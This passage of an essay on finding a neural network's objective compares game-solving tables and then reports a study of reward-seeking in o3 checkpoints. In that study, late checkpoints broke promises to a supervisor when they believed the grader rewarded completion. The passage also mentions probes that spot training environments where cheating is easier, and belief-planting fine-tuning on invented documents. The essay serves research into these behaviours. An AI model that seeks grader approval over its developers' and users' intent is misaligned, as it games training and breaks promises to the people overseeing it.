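In principle, a game could provide evidence about a network's objectives as well as its search. Researchers could solve the same game under two definitions of success and check which table a trained network's moves match. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

In the counter-taking game, the usual objective is to take the last counter. Suppose the alternative is to finish with the biggest lead in counters taken. If D(n) is the lead that the player to move can secure from a pile of n, then D(0) = 0 and

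D(n) = maximum over a of a − D(n − a),

where a is the number of counters taken. From a pile of 5, for instance, taking three leaves two, which the opponent takes, for a lead of one. Taking one counter wins under the usual rules, but it leaves four, and the opponent can then end up one counter ahead. Both objectives recommend taking everything from piles of 1, 2 and 3. They compare as follows on larger piles.

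| Counters left | Best move to take the last counter | Best move for the biggest lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | any, all lose | take 3 |
| 5 | take 1 | take 3 |
| 6 | take 2 | any, all equal |
| 7 | take 3 | any, all equal |
| 8 | any, all lose | take 2 or 3 |
| 9 | take 1 | take 3 |
| 10 | take 2 | take 3 |
| 11 | take 3 | take 3 |

The two objectives conflict only at piles of 5, 9 and 10 counters. A researcher could train networks on the other piles, using moves that are best for both objectives, and then test them on these three. Training scores could not show which objective a network had learned, as with the agent that saw only red doors. In the test, a network following the first table would take one, one and two counters, while one following the second would take three each time.

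Eleven piles are far too few for a real experiment. Pawn endings in chess would be better, with checkmate as one objective and being the first to promote a pawn as the other. A retrograde program could compute both tables by changing which finished positions count as wins. The researcher would train the network on positions where both objectives have the same single best move, and test it on positions where their single best moves differ. A network that matched neither table would also be informative, since it might have learned something nobody had thought of.

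This test would provide evidence about how a network generalises, but it wouldn't establish that the network represents an objective. In the small example, the rule "take two from a pile of 6, otherwise take as many as you can" makes no reference to a lead, yet it fits all the training moves and then follows the second table exactly.

To look for a represented objective, the researcher could train a network to play for either of two objectives, depending on a signal in its input, and then use patching to find which activations carry the signal. If copying those activations from one run into another made the network play by the other objective's table in positions it had never seen, they would be working somewhat like a variable that holds the objective. The network might still contain two separate sets of habits and a switch between them. A harder test would describe the objective in the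 input, for example by listing the value of each kind of finished position, and hold some objectives back from training. A network that played well for a new objective on the first attempt would be close to general search in Wentworth's sense. A retrograde program could grade its play by computing a table for each new objective.

### Goals that no table contains

Researchers have begun to measure the objectives of large models outside games, without exact answers to check against. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether language models pursue the approval of their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that pursues its approval behaves exactly like one that serves its users.

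To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believes. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy is more willing than the second to finish a task by any means, the model is giving the grader's preferences more weight than the leadership's. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and respond to that.

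Each set of documents has to describe both parties. When the documents in early trials described only one, the models guessed at the other. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. One task made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

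| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, and much less change in comparisons that didn't involve the grader. On the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The difference between the columns is therefore more meaningful than either percentage.

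The team also checked the method on three versions of an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. An auditor would similarly check a test for planning on networks with known algorithms. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, mostly coding, and to intermediate versions of o3.

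No game oracle could have supplied this evidence. A table can list the winning moves, but whether it is better to finish the task or keep the promise depends on whose preferences count. The finding also complicates the claim that a system's objective differs from its training objective. A model that seeks the grader's approval is pursuing something very close to what training rewarded, but its developers wanted something else. In chess, what training rewards and what the developers want are the same. A researcher could separate them by rewarding a network according to a table with deliberate errors, but the network would have no reason to represent the table as anyone's judgement.

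Researchers can also use the kinds of probing and intervention experiments they ran on Leela and the Sokoban networks to study more open-ended systems. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which probes on Claude Fable 5 distinguished training environments that were easier to cheat in from those that were harder. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

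The o3 results don't show whether the model searches. A model could favour the grader because it compares plans and picks the one with the highest expected reward, or because training gave it a habit of doing whatever a grader seems to like. Both would produce the same percentages. Studies of large models therefore provide good evidence about what a system pursues but little about how it chooses its actions. For the Sokoban network, the good evidence is about how it chooses its actions, and nobody has yet found strong evidence on both points for the same system.
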